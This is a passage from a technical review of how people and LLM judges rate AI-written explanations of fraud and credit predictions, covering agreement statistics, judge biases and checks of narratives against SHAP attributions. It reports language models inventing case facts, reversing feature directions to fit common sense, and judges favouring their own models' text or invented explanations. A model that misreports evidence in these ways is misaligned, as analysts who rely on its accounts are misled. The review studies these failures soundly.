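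Many papers describe kappa with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, such as "fair" for values from 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. The labels are only a convention and do not adjust for how common each category is. A table of the raters' choices, like the one above, is more informative.

### Longer scales and more raters

Cohen's kappa is suited to two raters and unordered categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Researchers therefore use other statistics for ordered scales and for more than two raters.

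| Statistic | Use | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | No credit |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scale | Partial credit |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered categories | No credit |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal version | Two or more raters, ordered scale, missing scores allowed | Partial credit |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, scores treated as quantities | Larger differences count for more |
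| Kendall's W | Several raters who rank the same items | Only the order of the items counts |

With linear weights on a five-point scale, weighted kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as three-quarters agreement and ratings of 1 and 5 as no agreement. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

The choice of statistic can change how closely raters seem to agree. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student policy chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52, because the raters often split between a 1 and a 2, which Fleiss' kappa counts as full disagreement. Some papers also report how often scores fall within one point of each other, which nearly always sounds good. For explanations of cyber-attack alerts, *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*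 (2026) reports 93.3% on this measure, while the human raters' weighted kappa was 0.41. Two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

Combining criteria can also make agreement look better than it is. The drug-discovery study reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for all its criteria combined, which is higher than the mean of the separate values. If every rater gives every explanation a 5 for grammar and a score from 1 to 3 for completeness, the combined figure will suggest some agreement even if the raters don't agree on which explanations are complete.

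### How much people agree about quality

People can agree well about fraud when the question has a fairly definite answer. In *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026), three annotators who read victims' posts and named the type of scam reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77.

Raters agree much less on the quality of an explanation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated answers about financial reports. Krippendorff's alpha for relevance ranged from 0.008 to 0.125 depending on the language model, barely better than chance. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five annotators scored explanations for 30 claims, and alpha was 0.36 for misleadingness but only 0.13 for soundness and 0.12 for readability.

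Feustel and colleagues found better agreement on coherence, which they defined as how logically an explanation flows and how well it fits the conversation. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters in each group who agreed most, among those with complete sets of scores.

| Criterion | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Usefulness | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Plausibility | 0.34 | 0.38 |
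| Factual correctness | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Raters agreed least on factual correctness, although facts ought to be less subjective than flow. A rater can judge flow by reading the answer, but checking facts means comparing each claim with the input data and the original explanation. Feustel and colleagues also point out that the answers were short paraphrases with few cues to help raters verify them. They suggest that a yes-or-no or percentage judgement of factual accuracy might work better than a five-point scale.

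Low agreement is partly due to the narrow range of scores. The average relevance scores in the financial study were all between 3.57 and 4.52, and when most answers seem fairly good, small differences in taste account for much of the variation. Raters may also rank the explanations in the same order even when some score more strictly than others. The fake-news study therefore used Kendall's W to compare the raters' rankings of the methods, and found them reasonably stable despite the low alphas. If the same is true of fraud explanations, ratings are better suited to choosing between two language models than to showing that one meets a required standard.

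Averaging over more raters reduces the noise, though not always by enough. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between texts. If its value for one rater is $\rho$, the value for the average of $k$ raters is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The highest single-rater value for relevance in the financial study was 0.119. The formula gives about 0.40 for the average of all five experts, so well over half of the variation in the averages would still come from the raters rather than the answers. If the single-rater value were 0.5, the value for the average of five raters would be 0.83.

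### Experts and laypeople

Who does the rating can change the result. Feustel and colleagues' abstract reports that experts found the language model's answers less factually accurate than the templates, while laypeople found them more accurate. The evidence for the two halves of that claim is quite different:

| Factual correctness (1 to 5) | Template | Language model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
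| Experts, all explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 | below 0.01 |
| Laypeople, all explanations | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |
| Experts, SHAP explanations | 4.55 | 2.35 | below 0.01 |
| Laypeople, SHAP explanations | 3.91 | 3.29 | 0.093 |

The laypeople preferred the language model overall, but a difference that large would often arise by chance, so it's safer to conclude that they didn't notice the problem the experts saw. For SHAP explanations, even the laypeople leaned towards the templates. The researchers had flipped the axis of the SHAP chart to make it easier to read, and the language model sometimes described the chart as if blue bars were negative, as they usually are. Lay participants still tended to prefer the model's answers for SHAP overall.

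The p-values probably overstate the certainty. The statistical test treats the experts' roughly 125 ratings of each type of answer as independent, but they came from a few people scoring the same 20 excerpts. The experts also gave the language model lower marks on average without agreeing on which answers were wrong, as the near-zero alpha indicates. One expert's mark for one explanation is therefore weak evidence of whether that explanation is accurate.

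Evidence from lending also suggests that professionals are harder to satisfy. In *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026) used data on US home loans to compare how credit-risk professionals and other people rated narratives on eight dimensions relevant to lending decisions. The professionals applied stricter standards of evidence. Scores from students or online volunteers are therefore a poor substitute for fraud analysts' scores, because an explanation that satisfies those groups could well disappoint an analyst.

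Experts don't always agree, though. The two money-laundering specialists had pass rates of 96% and 68%. Experts also still need the attributions to check a narrative. Zandi and colleagues found that the narratives reliably named the factors that had influenced a prediction but were less reliable about whether each factor had raised or lowered the risk. Narrative B also gets the direction of an effect wrong, which a rater can detect only by checking the attributions.

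## How do automated assessors score explanations, and do they agree with people?

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for a bank that wants to compare dozens of prompts, or to check every narrative before an analyst reads it. Software can produce far more ratings. For *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 ratings of explanations for film recommendations from 216 people, and almost nine million from 14 language models. Automated scores are only useful if they measure what people care about, and the older methods mostly don't.

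### Comparing a narrative with a reference text

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which researchers first used for translations and summaries, compare a text with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1, one of the simplest, is twice the number of words the two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts.

Suppose narrative A is the reference for the invented payment. The table shows how three other texts score.

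| Text | Right about the fraud score? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative A with "raised" changed to "lowered" and "rose" to "fell" | No | 0.95 |
| Narrative B | No | 0.41 |
| "An unusually large payment, a new device and a foreign shop pushed this score up." | Yes | 0.07 |

This ranking is the reverse of the correct one. In the altered version of A, everything suspicious about the payment counts as evidence that it was legitimate, but 38 of the 40 words match the original. B shares 17 words with A, and seven of them are "the". The correct sentence shares only "device" and "and" with A. Its short length limited its score to at most 0.55, and it scored below that because it uses different words.

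Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This should help the correct sentence, since "shop" and "merchant" have similar embeddings. It helps much less with catching reversed directions. In the simplest version, a text's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, so changing two words out of 40 moves it by at most a twentieth of the average distance between the old words and the new ones. That distance is usually small too, because "raised" and "lowered" appear in much the same sentences. Newer embeddings account for context and may do better, but a fraud team would have to test that before relying on them.

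Soh and colleagues rejected scoring by word overlap because several good reports can describe the same evidence in different words. The method also requires a reference text, and nobody has written one for a new alert.

A program can still check some facts if the explanation has a fixed format. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, language models must list items such as the time of an attacker's action and the name of a stolen file, and a program compares their answers with the known details of the attack. This works well for claims the format's designer anticipated, but it can't determine whether a paragraph is coherent.

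### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that receives an explanation and a rubric and returns scores. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), an early example of this for narrative explanations, used GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into prose about house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files, and then to grade that prose.

The designers first choose the criteria. Zytek and colleagues chose accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Fluency meant a close match to the style of a few narratives written by people. A program could calculate conciseness from the word count, without a language model.

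They also decide what evidence the judge receives. The Explingo grader got the SHAP values along with the narrative, so it had the information needed to catch a mistake like B's claim that the account's age raised the risk.

The scale can be very short. Explingo scored accuracy as 0 or 1 and completeness from 0 to 2. Asking for a grade on a two-point rubric worked better than asking a yes-or-no question, even though the answers carry the same information.

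The prompt then specifies the output. Some judges return only a number, and others must also give reasons. Zytek and colleagues found that accuracy grading improved when they prompted the model to reason step by step. Wardatzky and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and a reason of one or two sentences, in a format that a program could read. The program read 99.7% of the ratings. The failures included answers of "true" or "false" instead of a number.

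Many studies run the judge several times, because language models pick their words partly at random and can give the same text different scores. Explingo averaged five grades and would have raised a warning if fewer than four agreed, but this never happened. Other judges were less consistent. When Wardatzky and colleagues ran each model five times with a little randomness, three models gave identical outputs in over 70% of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half. The least consistent, MiniMax M2.5, did so in only 16.3%.

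Scores can be stable and still wrong, because a judge that overlooks a reversed direction once may well overlook it every time. So Zytek and colleagues tested their grader on 50 narratives whose quality they already knew. Of these, 34 were accurate, eight contained wrong values and eight gave the wrong direction for a contribution. An early version of the grader marked correct narratives as inaccurate if they left out some values. It also regularly missed wrong directions when the numbers were right, an error a busy analyst would also miss. Zytek and colleagues then added instructions about both problems to the grader's prompt.

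Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any narrative that the judge gives a low score and showing the analyst a chart of the attributions instead. A fraud team would need to test the judge before using it this way. It could build a similar test set in an afternoon by taking correct narratives and introducing one error into each.

### A judge for fraud reports

Soh and colleagues designed their judge specifically for fraud. GPT-5.5 gives each report a whole number from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the total is

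$$q = 0.35\,s_{\text{faith}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{graph}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{help}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{consis}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{concise}}$$

The weights come from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and reflect its experts' preferences. The largest weight goes to faithfulness, which here means how well the records support the report's claims. GPT-5.5 receives the case record and all the related records, even those that the system writing the report never opened. If a report claims that the same user wrote several other reviews in similar language, it should get high marks only if those reviews exist, the same user wrote them and the language is similar.

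The tests covered 400 cases from each of three datasets: Yelp reviews, Amazon video reviews and companies on a commercial advertising platform. The table shows the average scores on Yelp for Soh and colleagues' system and for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much larger model that saw only the review and its label.

| Criterion | Weight | Their system | DeepSeek-v4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (grounding) | 0.35 | 3.245 | 2.120 |
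| Graph grounding | 0.25 | 3.3625 | 1.000 |
| Helpfulness | 0.25 | 3.9925 | 2.345 |
| Consistency | 0.10 | 4.920 | 4.2375 |
| Conciseness | 0.05 | 4.830 | 4.800 |
| **Weighted total** | | **3.708** | **2.242** |
| Total with equal weights | | 4.07 | 2.90 |

For their system, the sum is 1.136 + 0.841 + 0.998 + 0.492 + 0.242, or 3.708 when the parts aren't rounded first. For DeepSeek, it is 0.742 + 0.250 + 0.586 + 0.424 + 0.240, or 2.242.

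Equal weights would raise both totals, because even a poor report can be short and agree with its label. DeepSeek's average would then be just below the pass mark of 3, although none of its 400 reports passed under the actual weights. A reader can therefore learn very little from a total of "about 4 out of 5" without knowing the weights.

Graph grounding accounts for about 40% of the gap between the two systems, and DeepSeek could not score well on it because it had no related records. DeepSeek may also have lost marks for faithfulness, because Soh and colleagues require every report to include a section on related records, and a model that has none may invent something to fill it. The comparison is good evidence that access to related records helps, but not that either model writes better explanations when both have the same information.

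Their system scored higher on the other datasets, with totals of 4.17 on Amazon and 4.10 on the advertising platform. On Yelp, its grounding score of 3.245 is only a little above the middle of the scale, so a fraud team would still have to check the claims in its explanations.

### Does GPT-5.5 agree with people about these reports?

Soh and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's totals with human scores for 20 Yelp reports and 20 Amazon reports. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the reports are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

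| | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Average difference between the totals | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Same pass-or-fail decision | 95% | 100% |

With only 20 reports, these correlations are rough estimates. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are about 0.4 to 0.9 for Yelp and about 0 to 0.75 for Amazon. GPT-5.5 probably ranks Yelp reports much as people do, but its agreement with people on Amazon reports could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to strong.

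The perfect agreement on which Amazon reports pass is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 judges reports as people do, because nearly 99% of the reports from Soh and colleagues' own system pass on that dataset. If most of the 20 reports came from that system, a judge that passed everything would have done just as well. The paper doesn't identify which systems wrote the reports, who rated them or how far the raters agreed. It compares only the totals, so GPT-5.5 could be good at judging helpfulness and bad at judging grounding, or the reverse. The human check also left out the advertising data, the only dataset from a company's actual risk-control work.

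The same rubric was used to select the system's training examples. For each training case, DeepSeek-v4-Pro wrote up to ten reports, and the first to score at least 4 and meet some formatting rules became a training example. A smaller model learned to imitate these examples, and GPT-5.5 then scored its reports. If GPT-5.5 overrates confident wording, for example, the selection would favour confident reports, the smaller model would learn to write them, and the final scores would rise without the reports improving.

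Selecting training examples by rubric score probably explains only a small part of the system's lead. When Soh and colleagues trained the model on all the examples instead, its results were only slightly worse. The biggest drop came when they stopped it from choosing which related records to open. Scores from human raters or a judge from another company would have been better evidence.

The Amazon results, where the system got its highest total, have a different problem because the "risky" label there comes from helpfulness votes. The total shows that the system can build a well-supported case for a label, but not that the case has anything to do with fraud. Human ratings against the same labels wouldn't reveal this either.

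### Where judges and people agree, and where they don't

The best agreement between automated and human scores comes from a study of phone scams. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, had language models read part of a call, predict what the scammer would say next and explain what the scammer wanted. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and two experts scored 200 answers from models without special training and 200 from models with it. The table shows Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

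| Pair | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Judge and expert 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But the judge and both experts had a reference answer for every item and were told to score only against it. They were mostly deciding whether two texts meant the same thing, which is much easier than deciding whether an explanation is good. Agreement was also measured by correlation, which would have been the same if the judge had scored every answer 0.2 too high.

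Fraud analysts rarely have reference answers to compare explanations with. The list of feature attributions can serve as a reference for which features drove a score, so a judge that receives the list has a task closer to grading against a reference answer. There is no similar reference for coherence or helpfulness.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared automated judges with people, without using reference answers. Thirty-eight people, mostly researchers and students, saw the measurements of iris flowers and guessed which of two species each flower belonged to. They were meant to rely only on an explanation of a model's prediction, which was either produced by LIME or based on similar flowers, though in some cases no explanation was given. They then rated the explanation on five statements, such as "I trust this explanation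 to guide my decision-making process". GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same tasks 38 times each.

People's ratings showed no significant difference between LIME and the similar flowers on any of the five statements, while GPT-4o's showed one on all five. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more perceptive, because the test divides the variation between types of explanation by the variation within each type, and GPT-4o's scores hardly changed from run to run. For understandability, the result was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. Running one model 38 times is more like asking one person 38 times than asking 38 people. A bank that compared two narrative formats this way could easily find a statistically significant difference that its analysts wouldn't notice.

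People and GPT-4o differed even more in their guesses. Only people's accuracy depended significantly on the explanation. GPT-4o's prompt included each flower's measurements and the averages for both species, so it could presumably work out the answer without the explanation. People had those numbers too, but they seem to have needed the explanation more. For the same reason, a language model that can already spot a fraudulent payment is a poor stand-in for an analyst who can't. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can assess subjective qualities but aren't ready to replace people. Both models are now old, but a stronger model would presumably depend on the explanation even less.

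The film study found that automated judges can agree with people and still be wrong. Its recommender links a viewer to a film through a chain of facts. For example, the viewer watched *Interstellar*, *Interstellar* is a drama, and the recommended film is also a drama. Wardatzky and colleagues asked a language model to explain such recommendations using 18 different prompts. Some prompts left out both the chain and the viewer's history, so the model made up the viewer's tastes and past viewing.

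People rated one of these invented versions highest, at an average of 3.63 out of 5, and explanations based on the chain of facts alone lowest, at 3.12. The LLM judges favoured the invented version by an even wider margin, giving the same two versions 3.55 and 2.61. In the fraud example, this is like preferring narrative C, with its imaginary test payments, to narrative A. A team that chose its judge because it agreed with people would have ended up with one that also preferred invented explanations.

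LLM judges and people agreed moderately at best on individual ratings. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to people, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, and larger models generally did better than small ones. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend judges with at least 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also recommend testing each criterion separately, because some gave very different results. People's highest average rating was for the statement that an explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation, while the judges' average for it was below 3. The two averages cover different sets of explanations, so the size of the gap means little. But analysts have to notice wrong predictions to catch false alarms, so leaving that criterion to an LLM judge would be risky.

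### What pushes a judge's scores up

Longer explanations tend to get higher scores. In the film study, the correlation between the number of words and the rating was 0.458 for people and 0.506 for LLM judges. Both groups also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read, the LLM judges more so. Longer texts may deserve some of their higher scores, since they can contain more information. The explanations based on the chain of facts were also the shortest, at about 28 words each, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate.

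To test an automated judge for length bias, researchers can add a sentence with no new information to an explanation, such as "Several aspects of this payment are unusual and deserve careful attention", and have the judge score it again. If the padded version regularly scores higher, the judge has a length bias. Comparing the judge's scores with people's wouldn't reveal this, because people seem to have much the same bias.

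When a judge compares several texts in one prompt, their order can affect the result. Wardatzky and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models tended to favour options later in a list, although they didn't measure this effect. Researchers can correct for it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a judge prefers narrative A to C in 70 of 100 comparisons when A comes second, but in only 50 of 100 when A comes first. The average of 60 is the fairer figure, and the other ten points are due to position. Scoring each explanation in its own prompt avoids this problem, but the order of the criteria could still affect the scores. The film study randomised the order of its six statements for people but kept it fixed for the models.

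They also cite research showing that models give higher scores to text from their own family of models. The film study doesn't measure this either, though the model that wrote all the explanations was also one of the 14 judges. Explingo's results raise the same doubt because GPT-4o graded its own narratives. Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5.5 to score text by models from other companies. To test for this bias, a bank could have two models write narratives for the same alerts, then have each model score both sets. If each gives its own narratives a higher score than the other model does, neither should be the only judge.

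An explanation can also affect a judge's rating of the thing being explained. In the film study, DeepSeek rated whether the recommended film was a good choice. Its average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on which version of the explanation it was given, even though the films stayed the same. If a bank uses a judge to assess whether an alert is justified, it should get that assessment before giving the judge the narrative.

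Among the judges, Gemma gave the highest ratings overall, and MiniMax and Claude gave the lowest. Explanations that average 4 from one judge may therefore be no better than explanations that average 3.5 from another.

### Correcting a judge's average

A small set of human ratings can correct a judge that is too generous or too strict. The judge scores every explanation, people score a random sample of them, and the corrected average is

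$$\text{judge's average for all} + (\text{people's average for the sample} - \text{judge's average for the sample})$$

Suppose an automated judge scores 1,000 narratives, and its scores average 4.10. People rate a random sample of 100 of these narratives. Their ratings average 3.65, while the judge's scores for the same 100 average 4.15. The judge scores about 0.50 too high, so the best estimate of the average people would have given all 1,000 is 4.10 − 0.50, or 3.60.

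The 100 human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 3.65, so the judge is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error from their ratings alone is about $1.98 \times 1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.20. The margin for the corrected average depends on how much the difference between the human score and the judge's score varies across narratives. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.6 with people's, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and the margin shrinks to 0.16. To get the same precision without the judge, people would have to rate more than 150 narratives.

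With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the differences would be 1.1 and the margin 0.22, which is wider than the margin without the judge. In this example, the judge helps only if the correlation is above 0.35. The Amazon figure of 0.46 would narrowly qualify, but its uncertainty range extends well below 0.35.

Applying this method to Soh and colleagues' figures shows which of their conclusions are safe. The average difference between GPT-5.5 and people on Amazon was 0.25, and the other error figures they report imply a margin of about 0.18, so the difference is probably real. They don't say which gave higher scores, so if the 20 reports were typical, the system's 4.17 should be either about 3.93 or about 4.42. Either way, it would remain far ahead of the next-best system, which scored 2.56, so the ranking is much more secure than the score.

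A team that compares two language models should correct the judge's scores for each model separately. If one model writes long narratives and the judge has a length bias, the scores might be 0.6 too high for that model and only 0.1 too high for the other. Applying the same correction to both would leave the first model with an unfair advantage.

The correction adjusts only the average score, so it can't show which narratives the judge got wrong. It also relies on people's scores being correct. If raters who don't see the attributions overrate narratives like B, the corrected average will be too high.

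## How is faithfulness checked when a language model narrates another model's attributions?

If a narrative wrongly states that the transaction amount raised the fraud score the most, the language model may have misreported the list of attributions, or it may have correctly copied a wrong list. Researchers have good methods for comparing the narrative with the list. Checking the list against the fraud model is harder because nobody has a correct list to compare it with.

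### Comparing the prose with the list

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced the method that most later studies in this section build on. A language model, called the extractor, reads the narrative and the names of the features, but not the attributions. For each feature in the narrative, it records how important the feature seems to be, whether it supposedly raised or lowered the score, and any value that the narrative states. An ordinary program then compares these entries with the SHAP table. The same formula gives the accuracy for rank, direction and value:

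$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j:\,x_j\neq\varnothing}\delta(x_j,x_j^*)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features in the narrative, and $m$ is the number for which it doesn't state the quantity. The narrative's claim about feature $j$ is $x_j$, the correct entry is $x_j^*$, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For narrative B about the invented payment, the comparison looks like this:

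| Feature in B | Claimed rank | True rank | Claimed direction | True direction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at 03:10 | 1 | 5 | Raised | Raised | Correct |
| Account open six years | 2 | 4 | Raised | Lowered | Correct |
| Device first seen today | 3 | 2 | Raised | Raised | Correct |

B scores 0/3 for rank, 2/3 for direction and 3/3 for value. Narrative A scores 3/3 on all three measures, and C scores 2/2.

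Rank accuracy counts a feature as wrong whether it is one place off or several, so swapping two neighbouring features produces two errors. A narrative that left out the amount but listed the device, the merchant's country and the account's age in the right order would score 0/3, the same as B, because every feature would be one place too high. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as an alternative. It is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The narrative without the amount would get 1, and B would get −1 because its order is reversed.

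Studies also treat missing values differently. Suppose a narrative covers four features, states values for two of them and gets one wrong. The formula above gives 1/2, but He and Martens count a missing value as correct, which gives 3/4. Value accuracies from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

A checker has to use the attributions for the individual case to determine whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. In the loan system that Pratama and Tseng audited, the applicant's income pushed the risk in its more common direction in only 53% of the cases they examined. For example, high income can raise the risk when the loan is large. A checker who assumed that a feature always works the same way would reject many correct narratives.

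### Omissions and inventions

Narrative C has perfect scores for rank, direction and value, even though it omits the foreign merchant and includes a made-up run of test payments. The formula leaves out any feature that the narrative doesn't mention, so the omission doesn't lower the scores. The test payments don't lower them either, because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drop anything that isn't on the list of features. A fraud team needs two more measures to catch these problems.

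Coverage measures omissions. The simplest version is the share of the most important features that the narrative names. A weighted version counts larger attributions for more:

$$\text{weighted coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j\in N}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\phi_j|}$$

$N$ is the set of features in the narrative, and $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$. The absolute attributions for the invented payment add up to 6.5, of which A's three features account for 5.4. *NEURON* (2026), a study of clinical explanations, reports a coverage of 0.94 for its narratives on a measure of this kind.

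To find invented claims, the checker lists every factual claim about the case and calculates the share that the evidence supports. C contains three such claims, and the record supports two.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/2 |
| Direction accuracy | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Value accuracy | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| Coverage of the three largest attributions | 3/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
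| Weighted coverage | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Supported facts about the case | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

Even a flawless narrative can cover only the attributions the language model receives. Pratama and Tseng put four features in their prompt, and these carried 72.3% of the total attribution on average, so the prompt left out more than a quarter. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues pass on the ten largest of 280 attributions. But accuracy fell when He and Martens doubled the number of features per narrative from four to eight.

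The strictest check for invented reasons requires every feature in the narrative to be on the list in the prompt. Pratama and Tseng recommend this test along with a direction check and a check that the narrative names the top feature. The loan narrative they audited fails all three, and one of the reasons it gives, the applicant's age, wasn't among the four features in the prompt. They suggest showing a fixed template whenever a narrative fails. But a bank may want a narrative to include true facts from the case record that played no part in the score. It could allow them in a separate paragraph headed "Other facts about this case" and check that paragraph against the record.

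Some claims aren't about the case. B's remark that fraudsters prize established accounts sounds like general knowledge, and neither the record nor the SHAP table can confirm it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable claims of this kind by their higher perplexity. They rewrote 47 claims by hand to make them less reasonable, and perplexity rose for 42 of them. The measure was much less useful when a language model wrote the unreasonable claims. When asked to explain SHAP tables with reversed directions, some models produced claims with lower perplexity than before, perhaps because the reasons they gave sounded natural.

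### Errors in the extraction

The checks are reliable only if the extractor reads the narrative correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the extractor on 60 narratives based on SHAP tables with shuffled values, and the check flagged every one. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that people had written from correct tables. Seven of those eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so only one flag was wrong.

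This is encouraging, but shuffling a table usually creates several errors, and the method had to catch only one. A subtle error in an otherwise correct narrative would be a harder test. Even for errors this large, 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked a newer extractor by hand and found 94 of 100 extractions fully correct. Only one of the six mistakes concerned a direction. They also chose an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the narratives.

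Ranks cause more trouble because prose is often vague about them. If a narrative describes one factor as "slightly" helpful and the next as a "minor" boost, a reader can't tell which mattered more. He and Martens had five language models extract each narrative's claims and took a majority vote. This reduced mistakes for most systems, but 18 faithful narratives written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 still received the wrong verdict. In four of those cases, all five extractors had misread the text. Wording such as "the second most important factor" would prevent many of these mistakes and be clearer to an analyst, though it makes the prose stiffer.

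### Where narratives go wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Each prompt included the three largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Rank accuracy | Direction accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
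| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

All five models were good at copying values, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would see little difference between them. They differed much more in direction accuracy, and the averages hide how often the small models got favourable features wrong. In about 86% of direction errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision, as B does with the six-year-old account. The two small models did this with more than half of the favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bank that runs a small model on its own hardware should therefore report direction accuracy separately for features that lowered the score.

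The errors were especially common when the attributions contradicted common sense. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did two other features that sound bad. GPT-4o mini never described any of these correctly. In a third of the cases from a dataset on secondary-school students, all three of the largest attributions favoured the student, so the prompt contained no obvious reason for the prediction of failure. Two of the models made one up. Some students who had never failed a class were described as having "faced challenges in the past".

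Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found the same tendency by reversing every direction in the SHAP tables. The four language models restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of the features, where a faithful narrative would have reported the reversed one. With genuine tables, they got at most about 4% of directions wrong.

This is a problem for fraud detection because a language model may well replace a fraud model's absurd reason with a sensible one. A test on typical alerts would miss most of these errors, so a test set should include many alerts with surprising attributions.

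The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini nearly always described it as unfavourable. Women were more likely to be in that range. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, and hiding the employees' sex from it would not have solved the problem.

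### Sending narratives back for correction

A system that can detect errors can also prompt the language model to fix them. He and Martens tested this on 100 narratives about exams, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. Their simplest design showed the narrator which features had errors in rank, direction or value. Another used a critic that also explained how to correct the errors. A third added feedback on coherence, mainly how well the text flowed. The narratives went through up to two rounds of revision. About 30 of the 100 were unfaithful at the start, and the table shows how many still were at the end.

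| Language model | Errors reported | Corrections suggested | Corrections and coherence feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could derive the corrections from the SHAP table in their prompt, while the other three models did better with explicit instructions. Adding coherence feedback made the results worse for every model, and Mistral ended up with more unfaithful narratives than it started with.

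Coherence feedback mostly harmed the order of the features. Claude's rank accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.860, while its direction accuracy rose from 0.958 to 0.980. The coherence critic might, for instance, suggest grouping similar features, which reads better but breaks the order of importance. An analyst may not care much whether the device or the merchant comes second, so the count of unfaithful narratives overstates the practical harm. However, the critic also sometimes suggested reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense.

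The design without coherence feedback also stopped revising each narrative once it passed the faithfulness check, whereas the design with coherence feedback put every narrative through all the rounds, even those that were already correct. Some of the new errors may therefore be due to the extra rewriting. A fairer test would have kept revising the narratives in both designs.

The counts also come from the same extractor that guided the revisions. If it overlooked an error, the narrator received no feedback on it and the narrative counted as faithful. He and Martens looked for correct narratives that the extractor had wrongly flagged, but not for errors it had missed. A bank that used this method should have a different model, or a person, check the final narratives.

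### Doing the arithmetic beforehand

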